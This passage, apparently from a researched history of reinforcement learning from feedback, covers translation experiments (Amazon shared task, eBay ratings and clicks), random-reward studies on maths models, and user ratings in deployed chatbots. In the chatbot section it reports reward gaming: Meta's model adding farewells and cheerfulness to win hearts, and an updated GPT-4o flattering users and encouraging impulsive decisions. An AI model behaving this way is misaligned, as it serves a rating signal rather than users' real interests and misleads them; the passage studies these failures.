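Amazon and Heidelberg University organised a public competition the same year, which Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*. Entrants started with a German-to-English system trained mostly on news and parliamentary text and had to adapt it to product descriptions. A service on Amazon's cloud sent each German sentence only after receiving a translation of the previous one. It returned a sentence-level BLEU score for only one translation per sentence. The main run contained 1,297,974 sentences.

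The hidden references were real product descriptions that Amazon's editors had corrected, and many were far from literal. For "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" ("burn time: at least 40 hours"), the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time". To add noise, the organisers took about half the data from English-to-German editing and reversed its direction, so some references were poorly written English originals, such as "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine". A good translation could therefore get a low score, as it might from a careless human rater.

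The organisers entered their own statistical and neural learners, and teams from the University of Maryland and the French laboratory LIMSI also took part. The LIMSI team fitted a linear regression to the scores to predict the rewards of unscored translations, and used the predictions to choose among candidates. This was a simple reward model, learned from simulated feedback and used without reinforcement learning. Sokolov and colleagues report totals for completed runs, but LIMSI's system is not among them.

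The next table divides the main totals by the number of sentences, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Used the scores to learn | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural, trained on the product references | No | 60.1 |
| Statistical, trained on the product references | No | 38.5 |
| Maryland, retrained on similar text | No | 19.1 |
| Neural, single scores | Yes | 18.3 |
| Statistical, unchanged | No | 17.7 |
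| Statistical, best of three learners | Yes | 17.4 |
| Neural, unchanged | No | 17.1 |
| Neural, single scores with running-average baseline | Yes | 16.4 |

The two reference-trained systems had an unfair advantage because they had trained on the correct answers to the test sentences. Among the others, only the neural learner without a baseline beat its own unchanged version, by 7 per cent. The running-average baseline that had helped in Heidelberg's earlier neural experiments made the result worse here.

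Sokolov and colleagues conclude that both statistical and neural learners could outperform their unchanged counterparts, but the totals support this only for the neural system. Exploration lowers the learners' totals somewhat, because the translations a system tries out are included. To measure progress, the organisers inserted the same 4,000 sentences at twelve points in the run. The unchanged systems stayed ahead on these sentences in BLEU computed over the whole set, though the best neural learner caught up on sentence-level BLEU, which it was trained to raise.

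Maryland's winning entry did not use the scores. The team picked the sentences in the general training data that were most similar to the German product sentences and retrained on those, which helped more than the 1.3 million judgements did.

### Whether the reward did the work

Choshen, Fox and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested whether the improvement from reinforcement learning depended on the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), they trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, and its score on news rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score reached 30.72.

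A constant reward can make a model's likely words even likelier, although the average update is zero. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, with a reward of 1 and a step size of 1. Nine times out of ten, it samples the likely word, and that word's logit rises by 0.1. One time in ten, it samples the other word, and the likely word's logit falls by 0.9. These changes cancel on average, but a given sentence beginning rarely comes up more than a few times in training, so in most cases the model gets only the small increases.

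Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, because probability piles up on the words that were already most likely. They suspected that a more concentrated distribution gives better BLEU scores whatever the reward. In their translation experiment, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure of how widely probability is spread, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. When they subtracted a constant to make the average reward zero, which normally speeds up learning, the system stopped improving. This is stronger evidence than the matching BLEU scores, because the subtraction removes the constant upward push but keeps the information in the reward.

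They also tested how large a mistake REINFORCE could correct. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 word pieces, they gave the correct word a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely words a reward of 1, and all other words 0. Within 100,000 steps, the correct word became the most likely only if it had started as the second most likely. In the real translation system, when the correct word was not the model's first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly corrects errors where the model already ranked the correct word close to the top.

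Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Kreutzer had an interest in the outcome because the criticism applied to her earlier methods, but the new experiments addressed a gap in the Jerusalem team's work. That team had trained with rewards on the same text collection used for pretraining, where the system had little left to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used TED talks for the reward training and compared two starting models, one pretrained on TED talks and one on news and similar text. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over three runs.

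| Training | Pretrained on TED talks | Pretrained on news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Five samples per sentence, rewards compared | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| References | – | 29.38 |

In the second column, the BLEU reward clearly matters. The constant reward made the distribution more peaked than the BLEU reward did but produced no gain, so peakedness alone can't explain the improvement. The constant reward made the model worse at the usual step size, so the identical score of 20.35 is presumably that of the untouched starting model. With a step size ten times smaller, the constant reward gained 0.09. Training the model on its own translations, which exposed it to TED talks without any feedback, produced a similarly small gain.

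The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. In the first column, the BLEU reward without a baseline beats the constant reward by only 0.11, which is close to what Choshen and colleagues found. A reward can help only if it adds information the model doesn't already have, so the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues are the most open to doubt, because their models had already seen nearly all the training sentences. The earlier Heidelberg experiments adapted systems to a new kind of text, so the large gains of their neural systems probably came from the scores. However, Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU in place of a human rater, and a system that can use an exact score may fail to learn from a noisy one.

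### Random rewards and mathematics

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) returned to the same question with much larger models. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for mathematics. The usual method, in which software checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones, raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, but they often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

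Their explanation starts with clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20 per cent in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push a token up and down equally on average while it stays within its limits, but beyond them clipping leaves a net push back towards the old value. A very likely token can cross only its lower limit, so any net push it gets is upwards.

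Clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write its solutions as code, without running it, and does better with this approach. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions written this way from 65 per cent to over 90. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, reports in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that tests without clipping supported this explanation.

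Wu and colleagues blame leaked test questions instead. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, against 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figure fell to zero. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these, random rewards did not, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

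Neither clipping bias nor contamination has been established as the explanation for the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach a model anything, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. The Llama result matters more for their case against contamination, because QwQ comes from Qwen's developers. They also find that clipping makes models more deterministic, but that this is not enough to improve them, much as Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found for peakiness in translation. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

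### The control that an experiment needs

To show that feedback caused an improvement after training, researchers need a second run with the same starting model, inputs and amount of training, but with rewards that carry no information about the outputs. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as "diagnostic controls". The table compares the gains in the experiments that included one. For translation, it uses the results for the plain BLEU reward without a baseline.

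| Experiment | Uninformative reward | Informative reward | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choshen and colleagues, familiar text (BLEU) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, familiar text (BLEU) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, new kind of text (BLEU) | 0.00 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Shao and colleagues, MATH-500 (percentage points) | 21.4 | 29.1 | 7.7 |

The right uninformative reward for a control depends on the algorithm. A constant reward is a fair control for plain REINFORCE, but a running-average baseline soon cancels it, and GRPO reduces it to zero from the start. The control model would then never change, and any gain from real feedback would look like learning. Shuffling the real scores among the outputs avoids this problem because the model gets the same mix of high and low scores, unrelated to quality.

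Training on shuffled scores may also damage a model, so the run with real feedback has to beat the starting model as well as the control. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official figures, and they argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with good prompting. Researchers need to choose the step size separately for the control, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment with a constant reward showed, and the test material must be new to the model. If the inputs are a new kind, researchers should also try adapting the model to them without feedback, as the Maryland team did in the shared task.

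Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor the shared task's organisers report a run with uninformative rewards, but the Heidelberg researchers included a control with randomised feedback in their 2018 study at eBay.

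## Learning from logged feedback, and the test on eBay

The algorithms in the simulated experiments update the model as judgements arrive. A company that did this with real customers would be running a model that nobody had tested in its current form. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) add in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that some users give inappropriate or malicious feedback. They mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse.

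Companies do have logs, however. A translation service can record each source sentence, the translation it showed and the user's reaction at almost no cost. Engineers can train a new model on these records and test it before release. But the users were reacting to an older system's translations, and the new model will produce different ones. Researchers call learning from such logs counterfactual learning, because they have to estimate how users would have reacted to the new model's translations.

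### Why the usual correction fails

Suppose an old system has two translations for a sentence. It shows the first to 80 out of 100 users, who give it an average reward of 0.5, and the second to the other 20, who give it 0.9. The average reward in the log is 0.58. A new system that showed each translation half the time would earn an average of 0.7, but the log's average is lower because 80 of its 100 entries are for the first translation.

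The standard correction, inverse propensity scoring, weights each entry by the new system's probability divided by the old one's. That gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first translation and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second. The weighted average is then (80 × 0.625 × 0.5 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.9)/100 = 0.7, which is correct. In general, for a log of $n$ entries,

$$\hat{V}_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

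where $r_t$ is the reward for the logged translation $y_t$ and $\mu$ is the old system's probability of showing it.

The correction works only if the old system sometimes showed the alternatives. Commercial systems normally display the single most probable translation every time, because showing a worse one as an experiment annoys customers. In the example, all 100 users would have seen the same translation. The log would hold no entries for the other, and no weight can restore them. Every $\mu$ equals 1, so the formula shrinks to a plain objective:

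$$\hat{V}_{\mathrm{plain}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Langford and colleagues showed in 2008 that counterfactual learning is impossible unless the old system explored enough. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) still tried it on translation, with logs from a system that did not explore. They found that the plain objective has a second defect, which can be repaired.

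### Reweighting the log

Suppose a log contains translations of two different sentences, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. If the new model gives each translation a probability of 0.2, the plain objective is (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2)/2 = 0.10. Doubling both probabilities doubles the objective to 0.20, although the model has learned nothing about which translation was better. Moving probability in the right direction, to 0.3 for the good translation and 0.1 for the bad one, only raises the objective to 0.14. If all rewards are positive, the plain objective is highest when every logged translation has a probability of 1, including the bad ones.

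Lawrence and her co-authors therefore divided each probability by the total probability of all the logged translations. In the form that the eBay study later used, the reweighted objective is

$$\hat{V}_{\mathrm{R}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}$$

The table applies both objectives to the two-sentence log. (The 2017 definition lacks the factor $1/n$, so its values are twice as large, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

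| Change to the model | Probability of the good translation | Probability of the bad translation | Plain | Reweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Double both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Shift towards the good one | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Make both certain | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Abandon the bad one, nearly abandon the good one | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.45 |

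Doubling both probabilities now leaves the objective unchanged, while the useful shift raises it from 0.25 to 0.35. Apart from the constant factor, the reweighted objective is an average of the logged rewards, weighted by the new model's probabilities. Raising the probability of a translation increases this average only if its reward is above the current average. The division therefore has much the same effect as a baseline in the online algorithms, because it pushes the probabilities of low-reward translations down instead of slightly up.

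The last row shows a new problem. The reweighted objective is highest when the model gives zero probability to every logged translation except those with the top reward, and even those may have only a tiny probability. A translation with a reward of 0.89 would lose all its probability if another had 0.9. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove this, along with the corresponding result for the plain objective, in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*. They also point out that nothing controls where the lost probability goes, so the model may give it to translations that no user has seen and that are worse than the logged ones. Stopping training early, when performance on separate validation data peaks, prevents the worst of these effects.

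### Adding a reward model

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler's second remedy supplies the missing judgements with a reward model. They fitted a model $\hat{r}$ to the log, so that it could predict a reward for any translation, and combined it with the reweighted objective. With $\bar{p}_\theta$ for the reweighted probability, the "doubly controlled" objective is

$$\hat{V}_{\mathrm{DC}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\left(r_t - c\,\hat{r}(x_t,y_t)\right)\bar{p}_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) + c\sum_{y}\hat{r}(x_t,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x_t)\right]$$

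Suppose the log contains "the house are small" with a reward of 0.3, and the reward model predicts 0.4 for it and 0.8 for "the house is small", which no user ever saw. With $c = 1$, the first term corrects the prediction for the logged translation by −0.1. The second term covers all candidates, so it moves probability from the logged translation towards the unseen one, which has the higher predicted reward. This helps as long as the reward model is roughly right. The constant $c$ can be set to 1 or, to minimise the noise, to the covariance of the actual and predicted rewards divided by the variance of the predicted rewards.

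They tested the method on older, statistical translation systems, using simulated feedback. An existing system translated German TED talks and French news commentary into English, always logging its most probable translation and that translation's BLEU score. The reward model, a random forest that averaged ten decision trees, predicted BLEU from the translation system's features. The table gives BLEU on test sentences.

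| Training | TED talks | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighted | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| Doubly controlled, $c = 1$ | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| Doubly controlled, best $c$ | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| With references | 25.58 | 28.08 |

On TED talks, the best version closed about 70 per cent of the gap to training with references, compared with 40 per cent on news. This is surprising because the reward model's prediction for a typical TED sentence was wrong by 15 BLEU points. But its errors largely cancelled, and its average prediction was off by only 0.67 points.

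When the team repeated the TED experiment with a log of randomly sampled translations, as the theory requires, the best gain was 2.09 points, compared with 2.02 before. They suggest that the variety of source sentences replaces deliberate exploration. The old system may translate the same German word as "small" in one sentence and "little" in another, so a log of many sentences still contains evidence about both words. The argument is plausible for words and phrases that recur often, but the log has no such evidence about translations the old system never chooses.

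By mid-2017, researchers at Heidelberg had combined two parts of the later RLHF method in translation. They fitted a reward model to scores and trained a policy on its predictions for outputs that had no score. The scores still came from hidden reference translations.

### Map queries with human feedback

Reweighting divides by a total over the whole log, or at least a large part of it. The 2017 experiments used batches of 10,000 or 30,000 sentences, which would not fit in memory with a neural network. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, solved this by computing the total with a slightly older copy of the weights and refreshing it four times per pass through the data. This allowed training in batches of 80.

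They also collected feedback from people. Their system was a semantic parser, which turns a question into a database query, in this case for OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Asking people for the right answer is impractical for many map questions. The answer to "How many hotels are there in Paris?" was 951, for example, and few people can write the query itself. But a user can check whether a query has the right parts if someone translates it into plain language.

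The feedback form showed the question above a short list of statements about the query, for example that the town was Paris or that the search was for hotels, and the user marked each one "Yes" or "No". There were eight types of statement. A program then traced each answer back to the query tokens that had produced the statement and gave them a reward of 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No". A user could therefore reject the town and still confirm the rest of the query.

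Nine recruited users judged the parser's queries for 995 of 1,000 questions; the other five queries were invalid. Each query was judged once, which took 16.4 seconds on average, or about four and a half hours in total. The users marked 531 queries as entirely correct. Lawrence and Riezler compared several ways of using the log, and repeated the comparison with simulated feedback on 22,765 queries. The scores are F1, which combines the share of questions the parser answered correctly with the share of its non-empty answers that were correct.

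| Training | Human feedback, 995 queries | Simulated feedback, 22,765 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Fully correct queries as if they were references | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Plain objective | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Rewards for each token | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Rewards for each token, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The best method gained 0.99 points from the human log, a small but statistically significant improvement, and 6.96 points from the simulated log. The paper's introduction gives the second gain as 7.45, but the results table does not support that figure. The larger gain probably reflects the amount of data more than the source of the feedback, since the simulated log was 23 times as big and the users were answering factual questions that left little room for personal preference. Most of the corrected errors involved map categories. For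 "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", the original parser had searched for retail land, and the retrained one searched for florists.

On human feedback, retraining on only the fully correct queries came within 0.65 points of the best method. This baseline treats the outputs that users approved as correct answers and uses no reinforcement learning. Lawrence and Riezler's best method also learns from the approved parts of flawed queries. They credit Iyer and colleagues with using real user feedback to improve a parser in 2017, although in that work experts corrected the queries that users rejected. The results for the map parser do not include a run with shuffled answers, so it is unclear how much the parser would have gained from further training on its own output.

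### Star ratings on eBay

The eBay study tested these methods on feedback from ordinary customers. Julia Kreutzer ran it as an intern at the company, with Shahram Khadivi and Evgeny Matusov of eBay and Stefan Riezler. The log contained 69,412 product titles that eBay's production system had translated from English into Spanish, with about 148,000 star ratings. Customers had rated about a third of the titles more than once, and the team averaged those ratings. Half the titles had five stars.

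Before training anything, Kreutzer and colleagues checked whether the stars measured translation quality. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, chosen to cover good and bad ratings evenly. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the customers' was −0.05, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order and 0 means no relation. For example, a Spanish title for a packet of bean seeds in three colours averaged one star from customers and 4.66 from the experts.

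The experts hardly agreed with one another either. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 if everyone agrees, was 0.12. This somewhat understates their agreement, because this kind of kappa treats four stars against five as a full disagreement, just like one against five. Still, it means the customers were not the only problem. Most eBay titles are strings of keywords, such as "Universal 4in1 Dual USB Car Charger Adapter", and the quality of their translations is hard to judge.

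Another three experts had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with each of 2,000 customer ratings. Their kappa was 0.45, and they accepted 42.3 per cent of the ratings by majority vote, mostly the high ones. Low ratings were the least trustworthy. Customers had no instructions about what the stars meant, and some may not have been rating the translation.

The team then took a neural system trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs of parliamentary text, film subtitles and similar material, and trained it further on the ratings. The earlier training data contained no product titles. The table gives the system's results on 1,000 new titles after this further training.

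| Training | Uses the stars | BLEU | TER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Reweighted objective | Yes | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Reweighted objective, shuffled stars | No | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Doubly controlled objective | Yes | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| All logged translations as references, maximum likelihood | No | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| All logged translations as references, mixed training | No | 34.47 | 47.97 |
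| Five-star translations only, mixed training | Yes | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Random selection of the same size, mixed training | No | 34.16 | 48.12 |

Training on the real star ratings and training on shuffled ones gave the same BLEU score, slightly below the model's starting score. The shuffled control, which the earlier simulated experiments lacked, shows that the model learned nothing useful from the ratings.

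The stars were the main reason the real run did no better than its control. The two could also have matched because neither changed the model much, since the step size for the reweighted objective was a thousand times smaller than for training on references, but the team's simulation makes this unlikely. They took 62,162 titles with reference translations and replaced the stars with BLEU scores, keeping the same algorithm and step size. The system rose from 28.38 to 30.19, and with shuffled scores it stayed at 28.20. The doubly controlled objective reached 31.11, close to the 31.78 of a system that could try out new translations and get scores for them. The translations in the simulation's log came from the model being trained and not from eBay's production system, but the results still show that the algorithm could learn from a good signal in this kind of text.

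The failure of the doubly controlled objective is more informative for the history of RLHF. Customers had judged a system's translations, the team had fitted a neural reward model to the judgements, and the translation model trained partly on that model's predictions for five new samples per title. These are the three steps of RLHF, carried out with real users 17 months before OpenAI's paper. But on titles held out from its training, the reward model's predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the actual stars, compared with 0.88 when the same kind of model learned to predict BLEU. Half the titles had five stars, so the model did best by predicting values near the average.

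Training against this reward model raised the predicted reward by 1.49 points, from 53.93, while BLEU hardly changed and TER became much worse. Kreutzer and her co-authors found that the reward model badly overrated translations with major faults. Christiano's team had seen the same kind of problem in games when they stopped collecting new comparisons. At eBay the log was fixed, so nobody could correct the reward model as the translations changed. The objective also had no KL penalty.

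### The gain from ignoring the stars

The large improvement in the table came from treating the logged translations as if a professional had written them. Maximum likelihood training on all of them raised BLEU by 3.60. "Mixed" training added a second term, in which the model sampled five translations of each title, scored them by BLEU against the logged one, and moved probability towards the better ones. This brought the total gain to 6.09 BLEU without using any star ratings.

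Keeping only the five-star translations did not help. This selection scored 34.35, against 34.16 for a random selection of the same size and 34.47 for the full log, and none of these differences is statistically significant. The authors conclude that the model benefited from seeing translated product titles, whatever their ratings. It could learn a good deal by imitating the production system, whose translations suited the shop better than its own. On a separate set of searches, the production system's translations contained 65.33 per cent of the words customers had typed, compared with 45.96 per cent for the untrained model's.

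This also explains why the reweighted objective did not provide the benefit. The team used a running-average baseline, so training made some logged translations more likely and others less likely, and these effects roughly cancel out if the ratings are noise. Maximum likelihood makes every logged translation more likely, which is the right approach when nearly all of them are better than the model's own.

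### Search clicks

For the second experiment, the team used searches on eBay's Spanish site. The site translated a customer's Spanish query into English, found matching products, and displayed their titles in Spanish. When the customer clicked on a product, the site logged the query, the title and the title's translation. After removing cases where the query translation or search had probably gone wrong, the team had 164,065 query–title pairs, 15 per cent of the original collection.

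They assumed that a customer who clicks on a result has found the sort of item he wanted, so the translated title should use his search words. One customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title in which the system had translated "lock" as "cerradura", a word for a door lock. The title contained one of his two search words, so its query recall was 0.5. During training, each word in a sampled translation was rewarded if it appeared in the query. Matching was approximate, allowing up to two changed letters in a short word, to handle misspellings and inflections.

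Kreutzer and her colleagues combined this reward with maximum likelihood training on the logged translations. Without the second part, the model would have learned to repeat the query and nothing else. The result was their best system, with a BLEU score of 34.52 and a query recall of 68.12 per cent, up from 28.38 and 45.96. (The paper's text puts the rise in recall at 12 points, but its own figures give 22.)

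Most of this improvement came from the product titles, as it had with the star ratings. The table compares the system with one that received mixed training on the same logged translations but without query rewards.

| Measure | Before | Logged translations only | With query rewards | Share of the gain from query rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 28.38 | 34.39 | 34.52 | 0.13 of 6.14 (2%) |
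| TER | 57.58 | 47.94 | 46.91 | 1.03 of 10.67 (10%) |
| Query recall | 45.96 | 63.21 | 68.12 | 4.91 of 22.16 (22%) |

Even the system without query rewards was trained on titles selected partly by customers' clicks. But mixed training on the star-rated titles, which did not involve clicks, gave almost the same results (34.47 BLEU and 62.92 per cent recall), so selecting titles by clicks added very little.

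The division depends on the choice of comparison. Maximum likelihood training alone reached a BLEU score of 31.89, and the query rewards raised that by 2.63 points. Scoring the samples against the logged translations, which requires no feedback from customers, raised it by 2.50. The published results do not include a run with mismatched queries, which would have shown how much the customers' words contributed.

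The increase in recall is the best evidence that the system learned from customers. Some increase was expected because training rewarded recall directly, but the new system also reached 68.12 per cent, compared with 65.33 per cent for the production system whose translations it had copied. Neither of the systems trained only on logged translations outperformed the production system. The examples suggest that the benefit was real but uneven. The system learned to translate "drill" as "taladro", as in the reference translation, instead of "perforadora". But it also translated "foundation" in a make-up set as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

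Another reason for caution in comparing this success with RLHF is that the feedback was a customer's query rather than a score for the displayed title. The team could use the customer's own words to score any translation of that title, including ones nobody had seen. In this respect a query is more like a fragment of a reference translation than a star rating, and it gave the team part of the information that full-information feedback would provide. The team measured the results with BLEU, TER and query recall, and left regular updates of the live system for future work.

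In the 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues concluded from the eBay ratings that human feedback can be noisy enough to prevent learning. They argued for more research on the interfaces for collecting it. Heidelberg's next study, a month after the eBay paper, put raters in controlled conditions.

### Thumbs ratings in deployed chatbots

Developers of large chatbots face eBay's problem on a much larger scale. Users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or, in some products, a heart, but few do. Most reward models in RLHF learn from paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but by 2025 companies were also training on users' own ratings.

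Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe an experiment with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users gave a heart, or "Love Reaction", to about 0.1 per cent of its messages. The team trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict the probability that a reply would get one. Users give hearts on purpose, so hearts are closer to eBay's star ratings than to its search clicks, although the team calls them implicit feedback.

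Unlike the stars, the hearts carried information that a model could learn. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of the chatbot with the reward model, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.12 at eBay, which was for individual titles, because averaging over thousands of replies removes most of the noise. Hearts and thumbs were also somewhat related to whether people came back. A user whose rate of thumbs-up was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 5 per cent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The figure for hearts was 8 per cent, while a similar increase in thumbs-down went with 7 per cent lower odds. These are correlations, and people who like a chatbot may simply rate it more kindly.

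The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards at once: helpfulness and safety, both from annotators, and the predicted hearts. They trained two versions, each giving the hearts a different weight, and tested both on live users with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
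| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise, from 1.0 to about 1.3 hearts per thousand messages, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 19 to 37 per cent. For the lower weight, the interval is from under 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

The chatbot earned the extra hearts partly by being more cheerful and partly by saying goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The version with the lower weight answered one greeting with a farewell, and the version with the higher weight sometimes repeated "bye" after every message from a user typing gibberish. The reward model had correctly learned what earns a heart, but it could barely distinguish true statements from false ones. It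 also tended to give low scores to justified refusals. Meta's annotator-based rewards and a KL penalty limited the damage but did not eliminate it.

OpenAI had a more public failure that spring with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and said it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a new reward signal based on these ratings.

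According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says they can favour agreeable answers. The other changes included memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates their effects from that of the ratings. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but this has not been established.

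OpenAI's tests before the release help explain why nobody stopped it. The company tried the new model on a small group of users and looked at measures that included thumbs ratings, which were also part of the training signal. Translation researchers had the same problem when they trained on BLEU and then measured success with BLEU. The new model did well with the users and on automatic evaluations, but none of those evaluations specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model seemed slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well.

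Meta has since described a more cautious use of ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 generations of a model for the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. The team also built models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written comments and whether a user would continue the conversation, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of these models, for thumbs-up and for continuing, to help choose which sampled replies to include in the training data.

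Their results suggest that reward models can still learn when raters disagree. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair, and reward models trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair did about as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs. In a test on unanimous pairs, their accuracies were 70.96 and 70.86 per cent respectively, compared with 66.84 before training. The improvement almost disappeared when the test used single judgements. Random disagreement of this kind averages out over many judgements, unlike preferences that raters share, such as a taste for flattery or warm goodbyes.

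The team also had trouble with a reward model trained on user traffic. It scored replies from their twelfth version higher in more than 70 per cent of comparisons, but people used the characters less in the live test. The replies were full of emojis, and the team had to change its annotator guidelines and training data. Nie and colleagues still regard the direct use of user signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

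## Reliable ratings and a learned reward model for translation

After eBay's star ratings failed as a training signal, the Heidelberg group suspected that the ratings had been too unreliable. For their 2018 study of ratings and preferences, Kreutzer and colleagues recruited their own raters, gave them instructions and measured how well they agreed. They then fitted a reward model to the judgements and used its scores to train a translation system. Collecting judgements, fitting a reward model and training on its scores are the three steps of RLHF. This time the translations improved, at least by automatic measures. The study was the closest the Heidelberg group came to OpenAI's method, which appeared 16 months later.

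### The raters and their task

The team translated German TED talks into English with two neural systems, one trained on news and other general text and the other then trained further on TED talks. They picked 400 sentences whose two translations were about equally long but differed widely in their similarity to the reference translation.

Sixteen university students fluent in German and English rated the 800 translations on a five-point scale, and another 14 chose between the two translations of each sentence or answered "no preference". Neither group saw a reference translation. A quarter of the items appeared twice to check whether raters were consistent. The published statistics imply that every rater judged every item, which would make about 16,000 ratings and 7,000 choices, including repeats.

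### Krippendorff's alpha

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

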